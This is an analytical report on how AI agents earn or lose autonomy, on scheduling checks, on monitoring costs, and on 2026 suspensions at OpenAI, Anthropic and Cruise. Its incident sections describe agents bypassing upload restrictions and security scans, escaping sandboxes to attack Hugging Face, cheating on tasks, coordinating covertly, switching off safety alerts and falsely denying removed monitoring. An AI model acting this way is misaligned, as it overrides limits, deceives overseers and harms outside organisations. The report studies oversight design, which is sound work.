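Several organisations have published levels of autonomy for AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) object that such lists don't explain how an agent moves between levels. They propose rules for this, as does the Cloud Security Alliance in its framework.

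| | Cloud Security Alliance | Weber and Taneja |
|---|---|---|
| What earns autonomy | The agent as a whole | Each skill separately |
| Levels | Intern (reads only), Junior (a person approves every action), Senior (acts, then notifies), Principal (autonomous within a domain) | Observe only, sandbox drafts, drafts for approval, autonomous under monitoring |
| Evidence for promotion | At least 2, 4 and 8 weeks at successive levels; accuracy above 95% to become Senior and 99% to become Principal; no critical incidents; security tests; business value | Fewer human corrections than three review windows earlier; corrections below a set limit; a quality score, if a validated scorer exists |
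| Who approves | Technical and business owners, then also the security team, then also a risk committee | A person, whose authorisation the system records |
| Demotion | Automatic after a significant incident | Automatic when corrections or unfamiliar inputs exceed a limit |

The Alliance's post gives few details about demotion. According to Agentic Trust's *Perspective*, which summarises the framework, a critical incident returns an agent to Intern, three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level, and a change to the underlying model resets the evaluation.

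Measuring probation in weeks is the weak point of the Alliance's scheme. An agent that writes forty reports a week writes 320 in the eight weeks before it can become a Principal, so zero critical incidents supports an upper bound of about 0.9% on its incident rate. An agent that does five tasks a week completes only 40 in that time, and the bound is about 7%. The 95% accuracy rule is also lenient. Over four weeks the coding agent would make 160 recommendations, and it could still pass if the engineer rejected seven. A careless agent that goes wrong in 5% of tasks would pass 45% of the time, and because the engineer stops its mistakes before they do any harm, they may never count as incidents.

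Weber and Taneja base each review on a fixed number of outputs rather than a period of time. Their skill-by-skill approach fits the company's problem better, since the coding agent failed at publishing, not testing. But their first condition requires the correction rate to fall. Read literally, it would stop an agent that never needed corrections from moving up, while one that started badly and improved could do so. They also leave users to choose the correction limit and the size of the review window.

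Few corrections may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, a problem that the Alliance mentions only as "approval fatigue". Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer corrects 2% of reports but finds only half of the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is probably nearer 4%. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes a scheme for agents that run computer networks in which repeated human overrides are grounds for reviewing the agent and possibly demoting it.

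Neither scheme offers real evidence for its thresholds. The Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent had more than 95% of its recommendations approved without changes after about a month. This example shows that an agent can meet the threshold, but not that agents that meet it are safer at the next level than agents that fall short. A June 2026 Alliance paper on putting the framework into practice kept the four levels and was open for peer review.

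Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as the judge. The average quality score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after they gave the agent structured guidance about how a professional works. They present this result as an illustration and report no significance tests. They did not promote or demote an agent during the pilot, so it could not show whether the promotion rules work.

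A proper test would promote some agents at a lower threshold and others at a higher one, then compare their incidents. Until someone does that, a company can borrow the structure of either scheme but should work out the numbers from its own losses. Published thresholds can be far too low. Rig's rule promotes an agent for a class of task after 20 successful runs with no rollbacks, which supports an upper bound of only about 14% on its failure rate. An agent that fails one time in twenty would pass 36% of the time.

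## Scheduling checks after the agent returns

Having an engineer read all forty of the coding agent's weekly reports costs the company 20 a day, and someone will eventually ask whether she can read fewer. The company has to decide how often to check, whether the agent should know when a check is coming, and when checking can stop. Economists have studied these questions for regulators, aid donors and companies with distant suppliers, but their answers rest on assumptions that software only partly meets.

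### When trust drifts between inspections

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models an agent whose quality is either good or bad. Occasional shocks can change the quality, and the chance that it is good after a shock equals the agent's effort at the time, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The principal cannot see the effort, and she can learn the quality only by paying for an inspection, which she can do at any time. She also decides at every moment whether to approve the agent's work.

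Between inspections she has only an estimate, *p*, of the probability that quality is good. Achim and Knoepfle call *p* her trust, though it is a belief about the agent, and she relies on the agent by approving. Her estimate falls while she expects the agent to slack and rises while she expects the agent to work.

If approving earns *H* when quality is good and loses *L* when it is bad, she should approve when p × H is at least (1 − p) × L. Suppose a good week from the coding agent earns 100 and a bad one loses 300. By approving, the company would expect to gain 20 a week at a trust level of 80%, break even at 75%, and lose 20 a week at 70%.

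The same comparison helps determine when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a shock comes every ten weeks on average, a benefit next week is worth about 0.95 times as much as the same benefit now, and the agent values approval enough to work for it. Solving the model's equations gives these schedules for two prices of a check.

| | A check costs 40 | A check costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without checking while the trust level is above | 85% | 92% |
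| Time without checks after a passed check | 11 days | 5.5 days |
| Withhold approval without checking while it is below | 44% | 20% |
| Time from a failed check to the next check | 5.8 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

When a check costs 40, the principal doesn't check again right after a pass, because the trust level is then 100% and paying to confirm it would be a waste. The agent knows that no check is coming for a while, so it makes no effort and the trust level falls. After 11 days it reaches 85%, and she starts checking at random, with the same probability each day, while still approving the work. The agent then gradually increases its effort, and the trust level settles near 80%, above the level at which she would stop approving.

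A failed check sets the trust level to zero. The principal withholds approval and at first doesn't check, because the agent would almost certainly fail again. If the agent works as hard as it can, the trust level climbs to 44% in just under six weeks, and she then makes one check on a date both sides can predict. If the agent passes, she approves its work again. If it fails, the wait starts over.

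Checks are random while trust is falling because the two sides' interests clash. The agent works only if a check is likely soon, and the principal wants to check only if she suspects that it has not been working. If she were certain to check on Monday, the agent would work beforehand, which would leave her little reason to check, and then the agent would have no reason to work. While trust is recovering, their interests align. The agent's work makes a pass more likely, which makes the check worth making, and expecting the check gives the agent a reason to work.

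This mutual dependence can also end the relationship. If the agent expects no check, it won't make an effort, and if the principal expects no effort, she won't check. Recovery and breakdown can both be stable outcomes with the same costs and benefits. Achim and Knoepfle propose that the agent report when it has improved and that the principal check as soon as it reports. They prove that, where these arrangements are feasible, the principal does at least as well with recovery as with breakdown, and at least as well with reports as with recovery alone. Reports are no use while trust is high, because the agent would always say whatever kept the principal from checking.

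Cheaper checks can hurt because part of the agent's reward is the time it spends unchecked. When the price of a check falls from 40 to 10, that time halves, and an agent that barely found the relationship worthwhile may stop trying. Achim and Knoepfle prove that this can happen in relationships that a failed check would end. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) finds a mixed effect in a model of a seller who tells buyers whether a product is good. With better detection, the seller settles for less trust but also lies less often.

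### Surprise checks and scheduled reviews

Achim and Knoepfle's principal checks only when doing so benefits her at that moment. They note that she would do better if she could commit to a policy in advance. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a principal who can commit, such as a regulator, and look for the best inspection schedule that keeps a firm at full effort all the time.

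If reviews are scheduled, the firm has reason to work hard just before each one and relax just after it. The reviews must therefore be close enough that the next one matters even on the day after the last. Assume the same shocks and discounting as before, and that full effort costs the firm a fifth of what a perfect reputation is worth. By Varas and colleagues' formulas, scheduled reviews must then come at least every eight weeks, but random checks only every fifteen and a half weeks on average. Random checks cost about half as much because the threat of a check is equally strong every day.

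However, some random checks come soon after the last one, when the principal already has a good idea of what they will find. If the firm needs no extra incentive and the principal only wants information, it is best to check on fixed dates, each set for when she has become uncertain enough to justify the cost. When she needs to both gather information and provide incentives, the best policy can be a break without checks followed by random ones. With a four-week break and the figures above, a regulator with many firms would inspect 35% of them when the break ends, and about 6% of those not yet inspected in each week after that.

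The time until the next check can depend on the result of the last one. Varas and colleagues give the example of British schools, where since 2009 inspectors have visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. They also find that, when information has value in itself, fixed dates work better for cheap inspections and random dates for expensive ones. The software company could therefore run its automated tests on a fixed schedule and have the engineer check the agent's work at random times.

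Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that periodic inspections are best when effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones when it mainly delays a breakdown. Random checks suit an agent that keeps to its permissions, because it is preventing a breakdown. A vendor working on a repair is closer to seeking a breakthrough, which favors periodic checks.

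### Checking less as the record grows

Neither model explains why a principal might gradually check less. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, adds the possibility that the agent is of a type that never deceives. In each round, the principal either trusts the agent or pays to find out whether it told the truth. She checks while her confidence in its honesty is below a cutoff, and each clean check raises that confidence.

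Suppose the company thinks the agent is 80% likely to be honest, and that a dishonest agent would deceive it in 30% of rounds. Only the rounds it checks can raise its confidence. One clean check raises the 80% to 85%, and five raise it to 96%. With a cutoff of 95%, the company would stop checking after the fifth.

In Lukyanov's model, the principal checks over a wider range of beliefs when the agent has more to gain from deceiving her, and over a narrower range when checks cost more. A penalty of limited length can produce the same cutoffs as ending the relationship, so a period of renewed checking may deter as well as dismissal would. The agent can see whether the principal checked, so one skipped check shows it that she is not the type who always checks. A company should therefore avoid showing its agent which reports the engineer read.

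*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) reaches a similar result in a different way. When a principal can commit to a plan in advance and wants the agent to keep working hard, the best plan makes checks rarer and more precise over time and ends the relationship at once after a bad result. For the coding agent, this would mean moving from a quick look at every report to a thorough audit of a few.

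Reducing checks over time is risky because an agent may behave well only until the checks become rare. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models a player that checks its partner every round until it has seen enough cooperation, three rounds in one illustration, and then checks only occasionally. It also models a partner that cooperates until that point and then betrays the player every time. If the player then checks in 10% of rounds, this partner gets away with nine betrayals on average before being caught. A company that reads a tenth of an agent's reports should therefore be able to tolerate about nine bad ones going unnoticed.

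### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

In the inspection models, checks are occasional because nobody can watch a supplier's factory all day. But a company can record everything its coding agent does and have another program examine the record continuously. It must then decide how closely to examine each session and when a human check is worth the expense.

The concept of effort may not apply to a language model. A model may cut corners because its training rewarded that, but it would presumably do so whether or not it passed a check last week. If so, it has no obvious equivalent of the idle spell after a passed check, or of the discouragement that easy-to-run checks are said to cause. For software, checks that are easier to run are probably better, as long as they don't interrupt too much good work.

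In Achim and Knoepfle's model, trust in the agent falls over time because a hidden shock may have made it worse. The coding agent's weights don't change between updates, so time alone does not make its clean record less informative in the same way. But its surroundings do change, including its files, its tools, the documents it reads and any notes it keeps between sessions. The company should therefore base its checks more on these changes and the number of tasks than on the calendar.

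The vendor fits the economic models better than the agent does, because it has to put effort into testing, its standards can slip without customers noticing, and it wants their approval. After a failed check, the company can set a retest date and invite the vendor to report sooner if the repair is ready. Otherwise the company may stop testing because it expects no repair, and the vendor may not make the repair because it expects no test.

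Surprise still matters if the agent may be deceptive, but for a different reason. In the models, random timing motivates the agent to work. With a deceptive agent, it keeps the check informative, because an agent that knows the date can behave well only on that date. Fixed dates are best for gathering information only if the agent's knowledge of the date doesn't affect what the inspector finds.

The company can tell the agent that it checks a sample of the agent's work, and then choose the sample after the work is finished. A program should choose at random, which also gives the company some of the commitment that Varas and colleagues assume, since a busy engineer can't quietly skip a week. Staged tests that might expose a deceptive agent should also come at irregular intervals, with some soon after each promotion, when an agent that had been waiting for the new permission could first misuse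 it.

### What continuous monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after security incidents that summer, estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The estimate covers inference (running existing models), and OpenAI says the share varies a lot between tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflects computing for internal research. The share may be different for customers who monitor simpler agents.

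In OpenAI's system, detectors check the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the model's actions and reasoning. Using the investigators only on flagged cases saves computing. If a detector added 2% to the computing and sent 6% of sessions to an investigator that used three times as much computing as the session itself, the two together would add 20%, compared with 300% for sending every session to that investigator.

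The other choice is how much of the work a monitor reviews at once. A single-action monitor checks whether each step is allowed. That works for short tasks, but a series of allowed steps can produce a result nobody would have approved. The coding agent might have permission to read customer files, write summaries and email outside testers. If it summarises a customer's file and emails the summary to a tester, it has leaked customer data even though each step was permitted.

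A whole-session monitor reviews everything the agent has done so far to assess what it is leading to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for a model that works for long periods. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, which is one reason an agent's behavior may get worse later in a session.

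To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The reruns could not reproduce the original sessions exactly, so the test is better evidence of whether the monitor helps than of how much it catches.

### The burden of false alarms

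Each alarm takes up somebody's time. If a monitor judges whole sessions, wrongly flags 0.5% of them, and the company's copies of the agent run 1,000 sessions a day, it raises about five false alarms a day. If it judges single actions with the same error rate and a session has 50 of them, it wrongly flags 22% of sessions, or more than 200 a day. A whole-session monitor can therefore raise fewer false alarms even if its error rate per judgement is higher, because it makes far fewer judgements.

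Even five false alarms a day can tire reviewers, who may then pay less attention to the next one. A sound agent that does something unsanctioned in 0.1% of sessions produces about one real incident a day, so only one alarm in six is real. The company can reduce this fatigue by letting the monitor pause only actions that would be hard to undo and collecting the other flagged actions for a daily review.

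A monitor that raises few alarms may be missing a lot. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitoring had found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed, but that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many it missed in real use.

For the most serious alarms, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This requires people on call at all hours. The software company could instead have the system pause the coding agent automatically and let the engineer look in the morning, since a nightly report can wait. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor cautious and then adjusted it to interrupt less. This is safer than starting with a lenient monitor, provided that someone retests it on known failures after each adjustment.

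### When to reduce checks and when to restore them

Suppose the coding agent's computing costs 30 a day, so monitoring it at OpenAI's rate costs 6. The monitor stops 80% of unsanctioned actions. The engineer independently stops 90% of those in the reports she reads, and reading all the reports costs 20 a day. As before, the agent's work is worth 100 a day after subtracting its computing costs. The table shows the company's expected daily gain.

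| Daily chance of an unsanctioned action | Loss if one gets through | Engineer reads all | Reads a quarter | Reads none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 64 | 12 | −6 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 73 | 81 | 84 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 74 | 87 | 92 |

The company can justify having the engineer read less by showing that the agent is ten times safer or by capping the loss, which is usually much quicker. It should leave the automatic monitor on because, in the last row, the monitor costs only 6 a day and the engineer's reading costs 20.

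Reading a quarter of the reports is never the best choice in the table, because every report costs the same to read and prevents the same expected loss. The reason to keep reading a sample is to notice when the agent changes. If errors began to appear in 5% of reports, an engineer who read four a week would have a 19% chance of seeing one each week. The chance would be 40% with ten reports a week and 87% with all forty.

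A reasonable plan is to cut the number of reports read each week from forty to twenty, then ten, then four, and to stay at four. The company should make each cut only once it has the evidence that the probation terms require. If the agent breaks those terms and the company suspends it, the company should read all its reports when it returns, for a period fixed in advance.

Full checks should also resume after a model update, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old record comes from a different set of weights. The company should ask the vendor for a fixed version, so that the model cannot change without the company knowing. Before the company switches versions, the engineer can run the new one on the tests she has kept back and on a tenth of the nightly reports while the old version writes the rest. After the switch, she should read everything for two weeks. If the new version makes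 errors in 5% of reports, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one in that time.

The company may then be able to taper the checks faster than it did the first time, depending on what caused the original fault. A corrected settings file survives an update, so the agent can return quickly to light checks if it passes. If the company fixed the fault through training, the update may have undone the fix, and the company should repeat the whole schedule.

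A more capable version may need wider checks than its predecessor had. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI was already monitoring tool use by models this capable during training and evaluation, and it then extended the monitoring to all other tool use by Astra. Likewise, if an update lets the coding agent work unattended for days instead of one night, the company should add a monitor that reviews whole sessions before the first long run, even if checks on single actions were enough for the old version.

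## Suspensions and returns on record

The software company and its coding agent are invented, but OpenAI dealt with a very similar public post in 2026. It withdrew models or stopped training several times that year, and later let most of the work resume. Anthropic did the same on a smaller scale. Most of the published accounts come from the developers.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. In one test, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had stopped when restrictions blocked the upload, but this one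 spent about an hour getting past them.

The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier, which looks like excessive persistence. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, so suspending the model could not take it back. Six later record submissions cite the method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

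In another task, the model tried to get solutions that other entrants had kept private. When a security scan blocked it, it took steps to evade the scan and openly stated that purpose to its user and in its written reasoning. This is hard to fit into the calculation with sound, careless and deceptive agents, because a deceptive agent would normally hide such a plan from its user, but a company that relied on the scan alone would have seen nothing.

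Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, a Romanian news report, describes what may be the same episode, dated 27 May. An internal model working on a mathematical proof proposed drawing on another team's work. The researcher told it to drop the idea, and it acknowledged the instruction but later went back to the idea. The researcher noticed before the monitor's alert arrived. OpenAI disabled the access keys and temporarily withdrew the model, then returned it with closer monitoring and limits on its internet access.

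Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added the monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then reran a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

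OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed in those reruns to be minor, but its own examples make that debatable. In one, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. Both are minor judged by the damage done. If OpenAI had instead suspended the model for any confirmed action outside its authority, the first would have sent it back to diagnosis.

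By 20 July OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since it restored limited internal access "several weeks ago". The 3/n rule applies to time as well as to tasks, so four weeks without a serious incident can't rule out a rate of three every four weeks. OpenAI described the pause, the repair and the return in the same post, so outsiders could not tell whether it had set its conditions for the return beforehand.

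### After the attack on Hugging Face

The next day OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, its agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were mostly trying to cheat on their tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them later joined the attack.

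OpenAI had already stopped and restarted this work once. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. But when heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the people who responded did not know what the messages meant. They closed the security gaps they had found, rebuilt the affected service and resumed the evaluations without diagnosing the agents' behaviour. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the rebuild to 8 July and shows that the agents had a new message board and internet access again the same day.

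After the attack, OpenAI identified four patterns in how the agents behaved: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The agents rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

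One agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face because it thought the attack was outside its instructions, but it proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

OpenAI also traced part of the problem to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Elaborate cheating became more common during that run, and the training then reinforced it.

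The evaluations had also run without many of the safeguards that protect customers. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model whose agents had played a smaller part in the attack, remained available to customers. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack, so it was partly testing the monitor on the same case it had used to improve it.

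OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model, which it had never intended to release. If the quarantine also shuts out researchers, they will find it harder to learn why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI also paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

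OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

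OpenAI paused in August partly because of the attack and partly because early evidence suggested that Astra, which had no part in the incident, might have critical cyber capabilities. The length of the pause therefore does not measure how seriously OpenAI took the attack. An engineer could check some of the conditions for resuming, such as whether a workload was properly isolated and whether a monitor covered it. But OpenAI also required "more evidence of alignment" before the largest run, without saying how much would be enough.

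To check whether its next model, Astra, had the same fault, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation. It added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a model would pursue them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Another test began just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer way, retry something similar or bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

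These designs are good because they recreate the circumstances of a real failure and give the model an honest alternative. But they compare two models that OpenAI had not quarantined, so they provide no evidence that anyone has repaired the quarantined model. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

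Outsiders examined the attack but not the terms of return. Two METR staff members and a researcher working for Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. METR's statement, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, lists OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies as outside their scope. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, but its summary of the incident doesn't name them.

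### The September pause

The next incident came during training, when an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post without access to the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it looked for the answers to what it guessed was a known benchmark, then reached a public chatbot and sent it questions. The likely cause is again that the agent persisted with a task it could not finish, together with a gap in the network restrictions.

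NDTV dates this to 2 September, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report, gives 20 September. Playtech's account of the same report also gives 20 September, so the earlier date is almost certainly a mistake.

The monitor worked better than the people and systems that responded to it. It flagged the behaviour in about 15 minutes, and a researcher began investigating three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts applied here, staff missed it by about two hours.

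OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having the system attacked again in tests. It abandoned the agent's own model ("We will not resume training this particular model"), although the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. A possible reason is that further penalties might have taught the model to hide such behaviour. OpenAI may also lose less by abandoning a half-trained model than one that customers depend on.

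OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the training incident, but some of the press connected it to different events. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents' conduct on US government websites in its headline. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the decision came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed those incidents, which dated from the summer. The disclosures may have influenced the timing, but nothing published settles whether they did. Teknisk Ukeblad also reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems arise.

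Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the pause began, this time without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents had first tried to break out of the new environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in a data-compression tool that much web software uses, so the exercise also helped outsiders. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that the attackers were the company's own strongest models. They may have missed flaws that other models in the same family would also miss.

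Both conditions restricted the models' environment, which helps only where the restrictions apply. OpenAI didn't claim that its models had stopped looking for ways out.

Internal use of the frontier models resumed on the same day, and two incidents followed within the week. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that had been told not to send messages about its task switched off automatic alerts to the security team. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitoring from a program and falsely told the user that it had not. The first agent seems to have badly misread its instruction. The second agent's false report is more worrying, unless it had lost track of its own changes. Neither incident affected an outside organisation.

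On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so it did not evaluate the October defences.

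### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

In late September, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, before any customer relied on it. Engadget reports that the model had shown more deception than its predecessors in internal tests. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, cites the Wall Street Journal and says the model had done worse in safety tests.

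OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, before the developer trains it to follow instructions and behave well. If the fault arose in the later stage, OpenAI can go back to the base and train it differently, as Anthropic's essay on bumpers recommends. If the fault was already in the base, the next version may have it too. The decision cost much less than withdrawing a released model would have, since no customer had built anything on the model, and this may be one reason OpenAI made it.

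### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had a comparable problem after the break-ins by its Claude models. In mid-August it still held that it did not need a pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop.

By the end of August, however, Anthropic had announced a partial pause of its own. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, training in its higher-risk environments. It later resumed the evaluations but kept some of the training environments paused. That order makes sense because an evaluation that wrongly has internet access becomes safe to run once someone disconnects it, while a faulty training environment changes the model itself.

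Anthropic slowed down again in November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused this delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, and smaller research continues in the meantime.

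The November delay is not a suspension in the sense used here, since no agent had done anything to prompt it. But Anthropic announced a condition for going ahead before it knew the result, which OpenAI had not clearly done in July. The condition is weak because it requires only that Anthropic itself be satisfied. UNN also points out that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, and attributes the difference to competition and investors.

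### Cruise, where a regulator decided

A suspension can also come from outside the company. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It called the cars unsafe for the public and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Part of the dispute was whether Cruise had promptly told officials that the car had dragged her, as the company said it had. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise would get the permits back only when the department was satisfied that it had met the requirements. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver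 in the car.

Cruise also stopped driverless operation in the other states and recalled its cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. In 2024 it resumed driving with safety drivers, first in Arizona and then in Texas. It was still some way from a full return when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

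Unlike in the other cases, a person had suffered serious injuries, the cars had competitors, and Cruise could not shorten the suspension by deciding that it had done enough. The wait was one of several things that ended the business. But an open-ended suspension is expensive for a company that loses money every month, and a principal who sets one should expect that the agent may never return. Cruise's supervised driving was a genuine probation, in which a person in each car could take over while the company gathered evidence.

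### Who judged the return

No outsider could refuse a return in any of the AI developers' cases, so all of these cases fall short of Shlegeris's standard, under which an independent group decides whether a scheming model may be used again. METR and Redwood Research had unusually close access to OpenAI for their pilot review, including internal code and some of the technical staff. But OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The reviewers could not independently disclose what the company removed.

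It makes sense for a developer to lead the diagnosis, since it has the logs, the weights and the training history. OpenAI also published facts that embarrassed it, such as the missed warning in May and the slow response in September. But a developer is a less reliable judge of whether its own repair is good enough, because commercial deadlines favour the more hopeful estimate. Axios noted, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for stock-market listings, and that differences over safety might put their releases on different timetables.

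In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, with a regulator able to block a dangerous release. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame points out that no such agreement exists yet.

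The clean periods on record are also short. OpenAI's largest training run restarted on 28 August, and the next serious training incident came 23 days later. Internal use resumed on 1 October, and two days later an agent switched off the security alerts. These intervals are too short to show that the repairs worked, but they don't show that the repairs failed either, because the incidents involved different models and tasks, and closer monitoring finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed. By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

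| Case | Diagnosis | Test of the repair | Probation terms | Checks after return | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Persistence; instructions lost in long sessions | Reruns of a small set of past incidents | Limited internal access; no published end date | Monitor of whole sessions, able to pause them | OpenAI |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, July to September 2026 | Four patterns of misconduct; safeguards missing from evaluations | Tests built from the attack, run on other models | Workloads back one by one; main model quarantined | Monitoring of all tool use in training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research examined the attack but not the remedies |
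| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Gap in network restrictions; slow response to the alert | AI agents attacking the new environment | No internet access in training; the model involved does not return | Monitoring as before; two added layers of blocking | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Reportedly, more deception in internal tests | None published | No release; base model reportedly kept | None needed while unreleased | OpenAI |
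| Anthropic, August 2026 | Exercises wrongly connected to the internet; models' own conduct | Reruns of the incidents and a rebuilt exercise | Evaluations back; some training environments still paused | METR to evaluate models and practices, agreed in October | Anthropic |
| Cruise, 2023 to 2024 | Wrong manoeuvre after a collision; disputed disclosure | Software recall, then supervised driving | A safety driver in every car | The safety driver | California's regulator, for driverless permits |
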